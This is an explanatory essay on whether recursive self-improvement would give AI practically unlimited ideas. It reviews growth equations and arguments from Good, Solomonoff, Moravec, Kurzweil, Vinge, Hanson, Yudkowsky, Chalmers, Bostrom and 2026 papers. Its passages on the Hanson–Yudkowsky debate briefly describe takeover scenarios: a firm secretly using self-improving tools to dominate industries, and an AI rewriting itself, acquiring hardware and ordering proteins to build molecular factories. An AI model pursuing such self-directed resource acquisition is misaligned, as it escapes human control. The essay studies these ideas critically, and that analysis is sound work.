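# Would recursive self-improvement give general AI practically unlimited ideas and inventiveness?

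## The claim and what would make it true

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems contribute to the research that builds better AI systems, which then do the same. Humans may still do much of the work, as they do today, or none of it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI capability grows ever faster because AI does the research. Some people go further and expect this process to give machines practically unlimited ideas in every field, not only in AI.

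Some people in the AI industry believe the claim. In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that leading developers believe machines are starting to accelerate their own evolution. A month later, Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, judged in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that, on preliminary evidence, an explosion driven by better software is possible.

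In the mechanism Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems that get better and cheaper at research amount to a larger research workforce, which then produces still better systems. They estimate the workforce's size from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, so the same computers could do the daily work of some 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that an AI as good as a top human researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even the low figure of two million is far more than the few thousand researchers the leading companies employ. These figures measure the size of the workforce rather than how much it would discover, though people understandably expect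 no shortage of ideas when they see them.

### Three questions in one claim

The phrase "practically unlimited ideas" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the rate of improvement would keep rising. The second is how high capability could go before it stopped rising. The third is whether skill at AI research would bring new ideas in medicine, physics or engineering.

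*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) rightly treats how smart machines can get and how quickly they get there as separate questions. A self-improvement loop could speed up sharply for six months and then stall slightly above the best human researchers, while a slower one could keep improving for a century and end far higher.

Reach is independent of both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In its economic models, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. The condition for AI algorithms to improve ever faster does not include broad capabilities, so the loop could in principle speed up while everything else moved at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge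 that separating the two so cleanly is a strong simplification, and that progress on narrow tasks may spill over.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, presents a much more hopeful view. It argues that AI able to substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. That may be right, but it assumes AI that can already do the work of researchers in general. An AI trained to improve AI would still have to show that it can do research in other fields.

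### What "practically unlimited" can mean

Taken literally, "unlimited" means infinite. Some equations for self-improvement do reach infinity at a finite date, and futurist writers took the word "singularity" from this mathematics. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modellers use such an equation because it fits well for a limited period before something else takes over, just as they use exponential growth to describe a young animal population. Chan and colleagues also rule out infinite progress, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware can run only so fast.

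Progress can also look infinite because of how it is measured. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails about once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the average time between failures is infinite, even though the machine has only become reliable at one kind of task.

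The serious version of the claim accepts that capability is finite, but holds that it might level off so far above the human range that the limit makes no difference to us. Ord points out that an explosion which ends many orders of magnitude above its starting point would still have covered an enormous range. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They write that such a system would still be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and that we cannot tell from the known limits of physics and logic whether a particular feat, such as a cure for ageing, lies within its power. So whether a limit matters to us depends on what we want the system to do. The limit may be far off for proving theorems but close for anything that needs a long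 trial on living people.

### The growth equation

Most of the dispute about speed is about one equation. The equation usually tracks algorithmic efficiency (A), which is the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms have since cut the training compute needed to match its basic performance by a factor of 700, or a factor of about two and a half each year.

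The other notion is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more researchers make half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

The equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side of the equation is the speed of improvement, meaning how much research raises efficiency per unit of time. On the right, k sets the time scale and p is the growth exponent. The exponent is an elasticity, so when A is one percent higher, improvement proceeds p percent faster. Acceleration depends on how this speed compares with the level already reached. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. At p = 0.5, doubling A raises the speed by only 41 percent, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. At p = 1.5, doubling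 A nearly triples the speed, so the percentage growth rate rises with A.

With k = 1 and a starting value of A = 1, the equation gives the following.

| Growth exponent p | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 2 | Time until A reaches one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite | 1.998 |

The bottom row reaches infinity because each doubling takes less time than the one before. At p = 1.5 the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, each about 71 percent as long as the last. Continued forever, these times add up to exactly 2, so infinitely many doublings happen before time 2. At p = 0.5 each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. If one unit of time were a year, a millionfold gain would take about two thousand years in the slowest case, fourteen years in the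 middle one and just under two years in the fastest.

Early on, however, the three curves are close together. At time 0.5 their values are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78. With rough measurements, it would be hard to tell at that stage which curve we were on, and Ord warns that our measures of machine intelligence are rough.

The equation puts no upper limit on A. Even at p = 0.5, A eventually passes every level, so p affects how fast capability would grow but can't be used to predict how high it would go. Ord attributes this to the equation's simple form. If we subtract a drag term that starts small and grows with A, the same early curve later levels off into an S shape. He also shows that other equations allow growth that overtakes every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

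If A measures efficiency, raising it doesn't necessarily make a system more inventive. A machine that runs on half the compute has the same ideas as before at half the price. Ord therefore says that models that use efficiency for A describe a "labour explosion", which supplies more workers but not cleverer ones. A developer can also use the savings to train a more capable system on the same chips. To analyse that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that research ability rises in proportion to efficiency, which they call questionable. The assumption could understate the gain in research ability, since a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

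Finally, whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of players' strength, have risen at a roughly steady pace. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, as Ord explains, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. A claim that AI progress is speeding up means little unless we know which measure A stands for.

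### Why a feedback loop is not enough

The fact that AI can improve AI does not by itself show that progress must run away, though arguments for an intelligence explosion often rest on it alone. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies arguably help to improve themselves. Better computer chips, for example, power better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues note, and AI has long helped to improve AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past advances have only weakly stimulated new ones, with an elasticity well below 1, and steady growth has required ever more research effort.

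The strength of the loop determines the outcome, and Cunningham and colleagues show how to calculate it. In their baseline model, efficiency affects its own further improvement along two paths. The first is direct, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The second runs through capability, because greater efficiency yields more capable AI, which finds more improvements. Multiplying the elasticities along each path and adding the two results gives the strength of the loop, which corresponds to p.

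An example with invented numbers shows how this sum determines whether the growth rate rises or falls. Suppose a one percent gain in efficiency slows discovery by 0.5 percent because the easy discoveries have already been made. Suppose the same gain also raises capability by 2 percent, and each percent of extra capability speeds discovery by 0.6 percent. The total is −0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the growth rate declines. If the 0.6 were 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise, even though the layout of the loop would be the same.

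Chan and colleagues do see something unusual in AI. As AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the work, and developers can use an improved program almost at once, whereas new chips take years to manufacture. This is a reason to think that the elasticities will rise, but they can also fall. For example, if the code that drives a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, further research on that code can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of the work much more than others, producing "growth spurts" that end when the parts it helps less hold back the rest. An exponent above 1 this year would therefore be important, but it would not guarantee that the exponent stays above 1 in later years.

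### Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Self-sustaining acceleration is growth that keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. Holding inputs constant is essential to the definition because they have grown very fast. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. Progress that speeds up because companies buy more chips is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop. AI revenue that pays for more chips also creates a loop, but it is slower and runs through the wider economy.

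Self-sustaining acceleration can happen without the full automation of AI research, and vice versa, although people often equate the two.

Even if machines took over every task in the laboratory, the exponent could still be 0.5. Discoveries would then get harder faster than the workforce improved, and the growth rate would fall with each doubling. Automation could still cause a large initial jump in the pace of progress. Ord considers a case in which it makes everything ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace, along with many of the dangers that people associate with an explosion, but progress would not accelerate after the initial jump.

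Acceleration is also possible without full automation. The baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues has a fixed number of human researchers working alongside the AI, and the total elasticity can still exceed 1. People might, for example, choose which experiments to run while increasingly skilled AI does the rest. The obvious risk is that choosing experiments becomes the bottleneck. Better AI would then add less and less, and the acceleration would end.

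Self-sustaining acceleration can also be gradual. Chan and colleagues call it necessary for an explosion driven by software, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient. If p = 1.01, the growth rate rises without end and the equation does reach infinity, but each doubling takes only 0.7 percent less time than the one before. The pace would take a hundred doublings to become twice as fast, and by then A would have grown by a factor of about 10^30. A process that close to the threshold would very probably have hit some ceiling long before anyone noticed that it was accelerating.

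## 1965 to 2003: Good's argument and the first equations

The argument that started the debate takes up only a few sentences of I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about how the brain represents meaning and how a machine might do the same. The argument contains no numbers. Good believed that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

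### The argument step by step

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

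The argument that a machine meeting the definition could design a better one is fairly strong. If people built the first such machine, it was the best that human designers could do at the time, and a better designer should be able to improve on it. But the definition compares the machine with "any man", and no single person builds a computer. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of an industry in which thousands of people divide the work.

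Good's machine surpasses people at chemistry and medicine from the start, so his definition also avoids a question that matters a great deal today, which is whether skill at designing machines carries over to other fields. A program that excelled only at AI research would not meet the definition. In the same paper, Good wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation but that people had more imagination, so an ultraintelligent machine would first have to surpass people in imagination.

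Good expected from the beginning that self-improving machines would produce new ideas in every field. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected medicine to make "giant strides every month". But he meant less by "explosive" than the word now suggests. In a note to the 1962 essay, he defined it as far faster than has ever happened before in any science, which doesn't require progress to be infinite or to accelerate forever. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

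### The premise that Good left out

The weakest step in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion needs a long run of improvements, and designing one better machine is only one improvement. Ord points out that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text. The missing premise is that each machine can design a successor that is better by enough to keep the sequence going.

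Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in the series is better than the one that designed it, yet the series levels off about 21 percent above the first machine. If every gain were 10 percent, the fiftieth successor would be about 117 times as good as the first machine. But if each round took a year, capability would grow by a steady 10 percent a year, which is not an explosion. The growth rate would rise only if the percentage gains got bigger or the rounds got shorter.

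Good came close to stating the missing premise in the 1962 essay. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more. People could then school this machine, explain to it how it was built and have it design a bigger, much more cost-effective successor. If a genius costs hardly more to build than an ordinary person, machines probably would not stall at the ordinary human level. But we can infer little from this comparison about the steps beyond Newton, because it includes no examples past him.

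Good considered the possibility of a ceiling. Machines might be superb at retrieving information and able to write music and poetry very quickly, but most of their work might look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. One possible cause was that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as the limit on the size of head a human body can carry. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor of the volume added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make progress on them.

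### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of machine learning, expressed the loop in equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He distinguished a machine with the problem-solving ability of one person in several fields from a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community. Good's definition treats these two milestones as one.

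The price of computing was halving about every four years at the time. Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this fall depends on the number of researchers. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the workforce has doubled and the price halves every two years. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial scientists for the same money, and they make computing cheaper still. His two equations are

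dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and the constant a is 0.173, which makes the price of computing halve every four years when c is 1. The first equation makes the community grow by the money spent times what the money buys. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Together they give

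dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

When the community is large, the c² term dominates, and the model becomes the growth equation with p = 2. Its solution reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. If each year's budget is enough to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community, that date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years away. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for much of the smaller budget.

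Solomonoff used the model to make a forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost 100 million dollars in 2025. With 10 million dollars spent each year from then on, research capacity in the model would become infinite about 11 years later, around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually show that the equations no longer apply, but he thought it very likely that research capacity could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

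To illustrate this, Solomonoff listed major advances of the previous century, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. This is close to the claim of practically unlimited ideas, and it assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries a hundred times as fast. In an afterthought, he went further and expected a large machine's output to rise by much more than its size, because its parts could share information in full detail, while human scientists have to talk to each other. He did not check either assumption against the history of science.

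### A sum that ends after four years

Ord gives a simpler version of the model. Suppose that AI does all the research needed to make computers faster. Each doubling of computing speed then doubles the speed of the digital researchers and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the time remaining before the end of year 4, so the researchers' speed has no limit.

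| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards | Research done so far, in years at the original speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times | 6 |
| 10th | 34 hours | about 1,000 times | 20 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million times | 40 |
| 30th | 0.12 seconds | about 1 billion times | 60 |

After thirty doublings the machines are a billion times as fast, but the last column shows that they have done only as much research as the original team would have done in 60 years. In this model, then, a fairly modest amount of new knowledge about computers produces an enormous gain in speed. The flood of ideas would have to come afterwards, when the machines worked on other problems, and only where a shortage of thinking was holding people back.

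The sum depends on several strong assumptions. One is that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but sustaining Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of chips, has taken more and more researchers. Ord adds that it has also taken more and more capital, and that physics must eventually limit this growth.

The time needed to make the chips is an even more obvious problem. In the four-year sum, someone has to design, manufacture and install the twentieth generation of computers within two minutes. Suppose instead that the first two years are split evenly between research and manufacturing, and that faster thinking shortens only the research. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year, so progress levels off at twice its original speed.

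Solomonoff recognised that computing had become cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but his belief that others would follow those was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

### How little the loop needs

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec explored whether the result depends on exponential improvement in computers. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and first assumed that each unit of knowledge added multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = exp(W). If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so that dW/dt = V, speed reaches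 infinity at a finite date. Speed still reaches infinity at a finite date if people keep working at a steady pace and the machines only gradually overtake them.

Moravec then called his own starting assumption "surely too optimistic". The assumption holds for independent inventions. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed and a better circuit doubles the number of components on a chip, together they give a fourfold gain. But much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing body of knowledge takes more computing time.

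He therefore weakened the link between knowledge and speed. To his surprise, the equation still produced an infinity at V = W², where ten times the knowledge gives only a hundred times the speed. Speed could grow this way if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. At V = W, there was no infinity and growth was exponential.

We can see the same difference by adding up the time that successive generations of computers take. Suppose that the first generation takes two years and that speed grows with the square of the generation number, so the tenth is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times. The generations then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. The total is finite even though speed grows far more slowly in the long run than it would with repeated doubling. If the tenth generation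 is only 10 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 20 times, the total has no limit, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to pass 20 years. Ord credits Moravec with finding the boundary between the two cases, which is only slightly above the second. For the total to be finite, the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor greater than n × log n × log(log n) and so on.

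So computers do not have to improve exponentially with knowledge for the loop to run away. But Moravec relaxed only one assumption. He still assumed that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge, regardless of how much is already known. If each discovery instead takes effort in proportion to existing knowledge, then with V = W² the equation becomes dW/dt = W²/W = W, and growth is exponential again. The growth rate therefore depends as much on how hard new knowledge is to find as on how much it improves computers.

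Moravec returned to the subject in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), using the growth equation with an adjustable exponent, p. Any p above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, but that date gets later as p approaches 1. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the equation reaches infinity at time 1 for p = 2, time 10 for p = 1.1 and time 100 for p = 1.01.

### Kurzweil's alternative

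The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, but he thought a mathematical one unlikely. Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil preferred the equation

dA/dt = kA log A

The percentage growth rate in this equation is k log A, which rises slowly as A rises. A must be squared to double the growth rate. A therefore grows double-exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and the number of zeros doubles in each period, the next values are 100, 10,000 and 100 million. This growth overtakes every ordinary exponential, but A remains finite at every date.

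Kurzweil justified this form by arguing that progress depends on the number of researchers and how much each contributes. If there are A researchers, and each one's contribution grows in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, their combined contribution is proportional to A log A. He also believed that long-run data on technology already showed double-exponential growth. That is hard to establish, because Moravec noted that even his own curve, which reaches infinity in a finite time, might look exponential at one stage.

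Kurzweil rejected the infinity because a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge or infinite information processing. This is true, but it also counts against his own equation. In the example with the zeros, A passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, within seven periods. A finite world rules out every curve that grows without limit, including an ordinary exponential, so finiteness alone gives no reason to choose his equation.

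Small changes to the equation also change its result. Moravec tried a similar equation, with 1 + log A in place of log A, and found double-exponential growth that did not reach infinity in finite time. When he squared the logarithm, it did. Ord says the range between exponential growth and growth to infinity is narrow in equations of this kind, and warns that duplicated work or a growing scarcity of easy ideas could easily push growth out of that range.

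### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a point where "our old models must be discarded", which doesn't require anything to become infinite. He gave this description in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought science-fiction writers had already run into the problem. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they could not imagine. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

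If we cannot foresee what a superhuman mind would do, we cannot foresee that it would have unlimited ideas either, though people often confuse unpredictability with unlimited inventiveness. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies for the period after the singularity. His main one was that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such mental trials at much higher speed to bring a change just as large. The analogy is weaker where the trial has to be physical, as when a chemist must mix two substances to find out how they react.

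Vinge himself doubted that speed is enough. He called a mind that merely thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and distinguished it from a strongly superhuman one, which is better in kind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of that life would add up to any human insight. The same question applies to the four-year sum, which only produces faster researchers. A thousand years of human thought would clearly produce much more than a thousand years of a dog's, but the example shows that some ideas may be out of reach for a given mind however long it works.

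Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen. He said that the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had made widely respected arguments against thinking machines. He also took seriously a disagreement about hardware at a 1992 workshop, where most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak.

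If Penrose, Searle or that minority were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Chips kept improving after that date, but his account of how the loop could fail does not depend on it. Designs might become too complicated for people to improve unaided before machines were good enough to help. The world would then have very powerful computers but no way to improve them further. Vinge thought that people would probably see this as a golden age, but that it would also be "an end of progress".

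## 2008 to 2018: The dispute over whether more intelligence keeps paying off

From 2008, researchers mainly disputed the premise missing from Good's argument, that each machine can design a sufficiently better successor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) described this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which increase the amount of work it can do. Progress speeds up if a given amount of work produces a large increase, but if the increase is very small, progress slows down even as the mind gets cleverer.

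### What feedback adds

Yudkowsky first made his case in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December, he argued that a process that is good at improving other processes would either stall or take off once it was applied to itself. He thought such a process was extremely unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace.

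In the comments on another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he told Hanson what he meant by recursion. While outsiders improve a system, its ability follows some curve y = F(t), where t is time. Once the system improves itself, the equation becomes dy/dt = F(y), because a better system makes improvements faster.

The effect depends on F's shape. Aaron, a theorist who posted on the forum LessWrong, used a toy model that makes this easy to calculate. In the model, intelligence depends on the total research done so far, and the machine does research at a speed equal to its intelligence. The table applies the model to four cases. Each starts with 2 units of research done, and outside researchers would add one unit per period.

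| Intelligence equals | After 100 periods of outside research | After 100 periods of research by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| the logarithm of research done | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| the square root of research done | 10 | 51 |
| research done | 102 | about 5 × 10^43 |
| the square of research done | 10,404 | infinite |

Feedback makes a very large difference in the bottom two rows and almost none in the top one. The square-root row is a problem for the claim that a system must either stall or take off, because the machine's intelligence keeps rising by half a unit every period. Feedback alone therefore doesn't show that the returns are high, and Yudkowsky needed a separate reason to think they are.

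Yudkowsky acknowledged to Hanson that most AIs would not take off, and gave the example of a compiler that optimises its own code. The compiler then runs faster, but it still makes the same changes to programs as before, so a second pass on itself achieves nothing. Hanson replied that it was an open question which sorts of AI would have the kind of recursion Yudkowsky described.

### The evidence from human evolution

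Yudkowsky's main reason to expect high returns was the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence took exponentially more work, the later step should have taken far longer than it did.

Yudkowsky also argued from brain size, and summarised the argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection should stop enlarging the brain once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighs the energy it needs. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so he inferred that extra tissue had become more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software"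 had improved.

Neither inference is secure. Brains might have grown because a richer diet made it easier to supply them with energy. A commenter on *AI Go Foom*, an instalment of the debate, noted that the timing argument assumes selection for intelligence did not get stronger. If clever rivals made intelligence more useful, selection may have strengthened enough to offset falling returns, and the pace would have looked constant. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another, as when modelling other minds helped our ancestors to model their own, but he said that nobody could speak about this with authority.

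The evolutionary record is evidence against the view that intelligence just above an ape's is prohibitively hard to reach. It provides much less evidence about intelligence above the human level, or about how easily an engineer could make improvements that natural selection found by trial and error.

Yudkowsky also argued that economic history understates what an AI could do. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better basic mental algorithms. An AI could reinvest in all three. This is a good reason to expect stronger feedback than in a human economy, but it doesn't establish how much stronger. If the algorithms are very hard to improve, this extra reinvestment would add little.

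He illustrated why the amount matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. In that reactor, every 10,000 neutrons led to 10,006 in the next generation, and their number doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by the same factor per generation on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

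Yudkowsky said that he did not mean the reactor comparison as an argument by analogy, and it would be a weak one. A reactor's multiplication factor stays roughly constant as the neutrons multiply, whereas each improvement to a mind could make the next one easier or harder. Fermi could also calculate in advance when the reaction would sustain itself, but Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

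He set out three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one would. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. In an "explosion", one AI rewrites its own software, acquires far more hardware, learns to predict protein structures, and uses custom proteins ordered from laboratories to build molecular factories.

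The last of these outcomes would require such a machine to come up easily with ideas in biology that work after very little testing. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures in 2020. It has been very useful to biologists, but it has not led to molecular factories. A much more general AI might do better, but predicting structures was evidently only one of the obstacles.

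### One mind or thousands of contributors

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange as a book. Hanson began by asking readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools using those same tools, and to keep the results secret until it can take over most industries. He thought investors should want strong evidence before they believed such a plan would work. Tools often improve one another, he argued, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

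The closest real case Hanson knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at improving computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

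Yudkowsky answered that the feedback in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak. He said the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he compared weak feedback to a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. After 50 years he still has $10,000, but he would have about $115,000 if he had reinvested the income at the same rate. Engelbart's tools saved his programmers time but did not give them better brains for inventing the next tools.

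This answer is reasonable but hard to test, because any project that fails to take off can be called not recursive enough. Hanson wrote that if recursion is a definite change in the growth equation, a project either has it or lacks it, so "not recursive enough" makes no sense. But Engelbart's failure involved only one weak loop between people and their tools, so it is little evidence about machines that redesign themselves.

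Yudkowsky also doubted that large communities are as effective as Hanson believed. In his 2017 reply, he cited the chess champion Garry Kasparov's win over a team of thousands of players, who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves online. He argued that people combine badly because speech is a slow way to connect brains. But a chess position needs only one good move, so most of the players were duplicating each other's work. A large group can contribute more to building computers, which involves thousands of different jobs.

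Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their exchange suggests. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had predicted that an economy with AI workers would take between a month and a year to double. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson argued that the whole economy would speed up together, so no single project could get far ahead of the others. This matters more for who holds power than for the supply of ideas, because thousands of firms copying each other's improvements could be as inventive as one machine. But Hanson's forecast relied on plentiful workers with human-level ability and did not cover machines smarter than people.

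### Must each gain be as large as the last?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He argued that someone would build AI at least as intelligent as an average person, and that AI more intelligent than any person would soon follow. Soon after that, there would be AI as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. By "soon" he meant within decades, provided that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevented it.

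Human-level AI can lead to something better only if people built it by a method they can improve. Copying a human brain would not be enough by itself, because a more exact copy is no cleverer. Chalmers thought machine learning would qualify, since researchers can improve a learning algorithm.

Everything beyond that point depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every gain is 10 percent, for example, 49 rounds give a hundredfold increase. The thesis only has to hold for enough rounds along one line of designs, not forever or for every kind of system. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he called it "the key issue".

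He regarded diminishing returns, with each gain smaller than the last, as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubted they would occur because small differences in ability among people produce large differences in what they design. He observed that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But this compares people at one moment in history, after others had prepared the mathematics and the electronics. We can't infer from it whether a mind slightly better than Turing's would have gone proportionately further.

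The thesis also leaves out how long each round takes. If the first of the 49 rounds takes a day and each round takes 10 percent longer than the one before, the series takes about three years, but if each takes twice as long as the one before, it takes more than a trillion years. To show that the later rounds would be quick, Chalmers had to add the premise that the machines would run on hardware much faster than ours.

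In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed that the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once a machine does most of the work on itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential. If it rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p is 1 minus the elasticity of recalcitrance with respect to intelligence.

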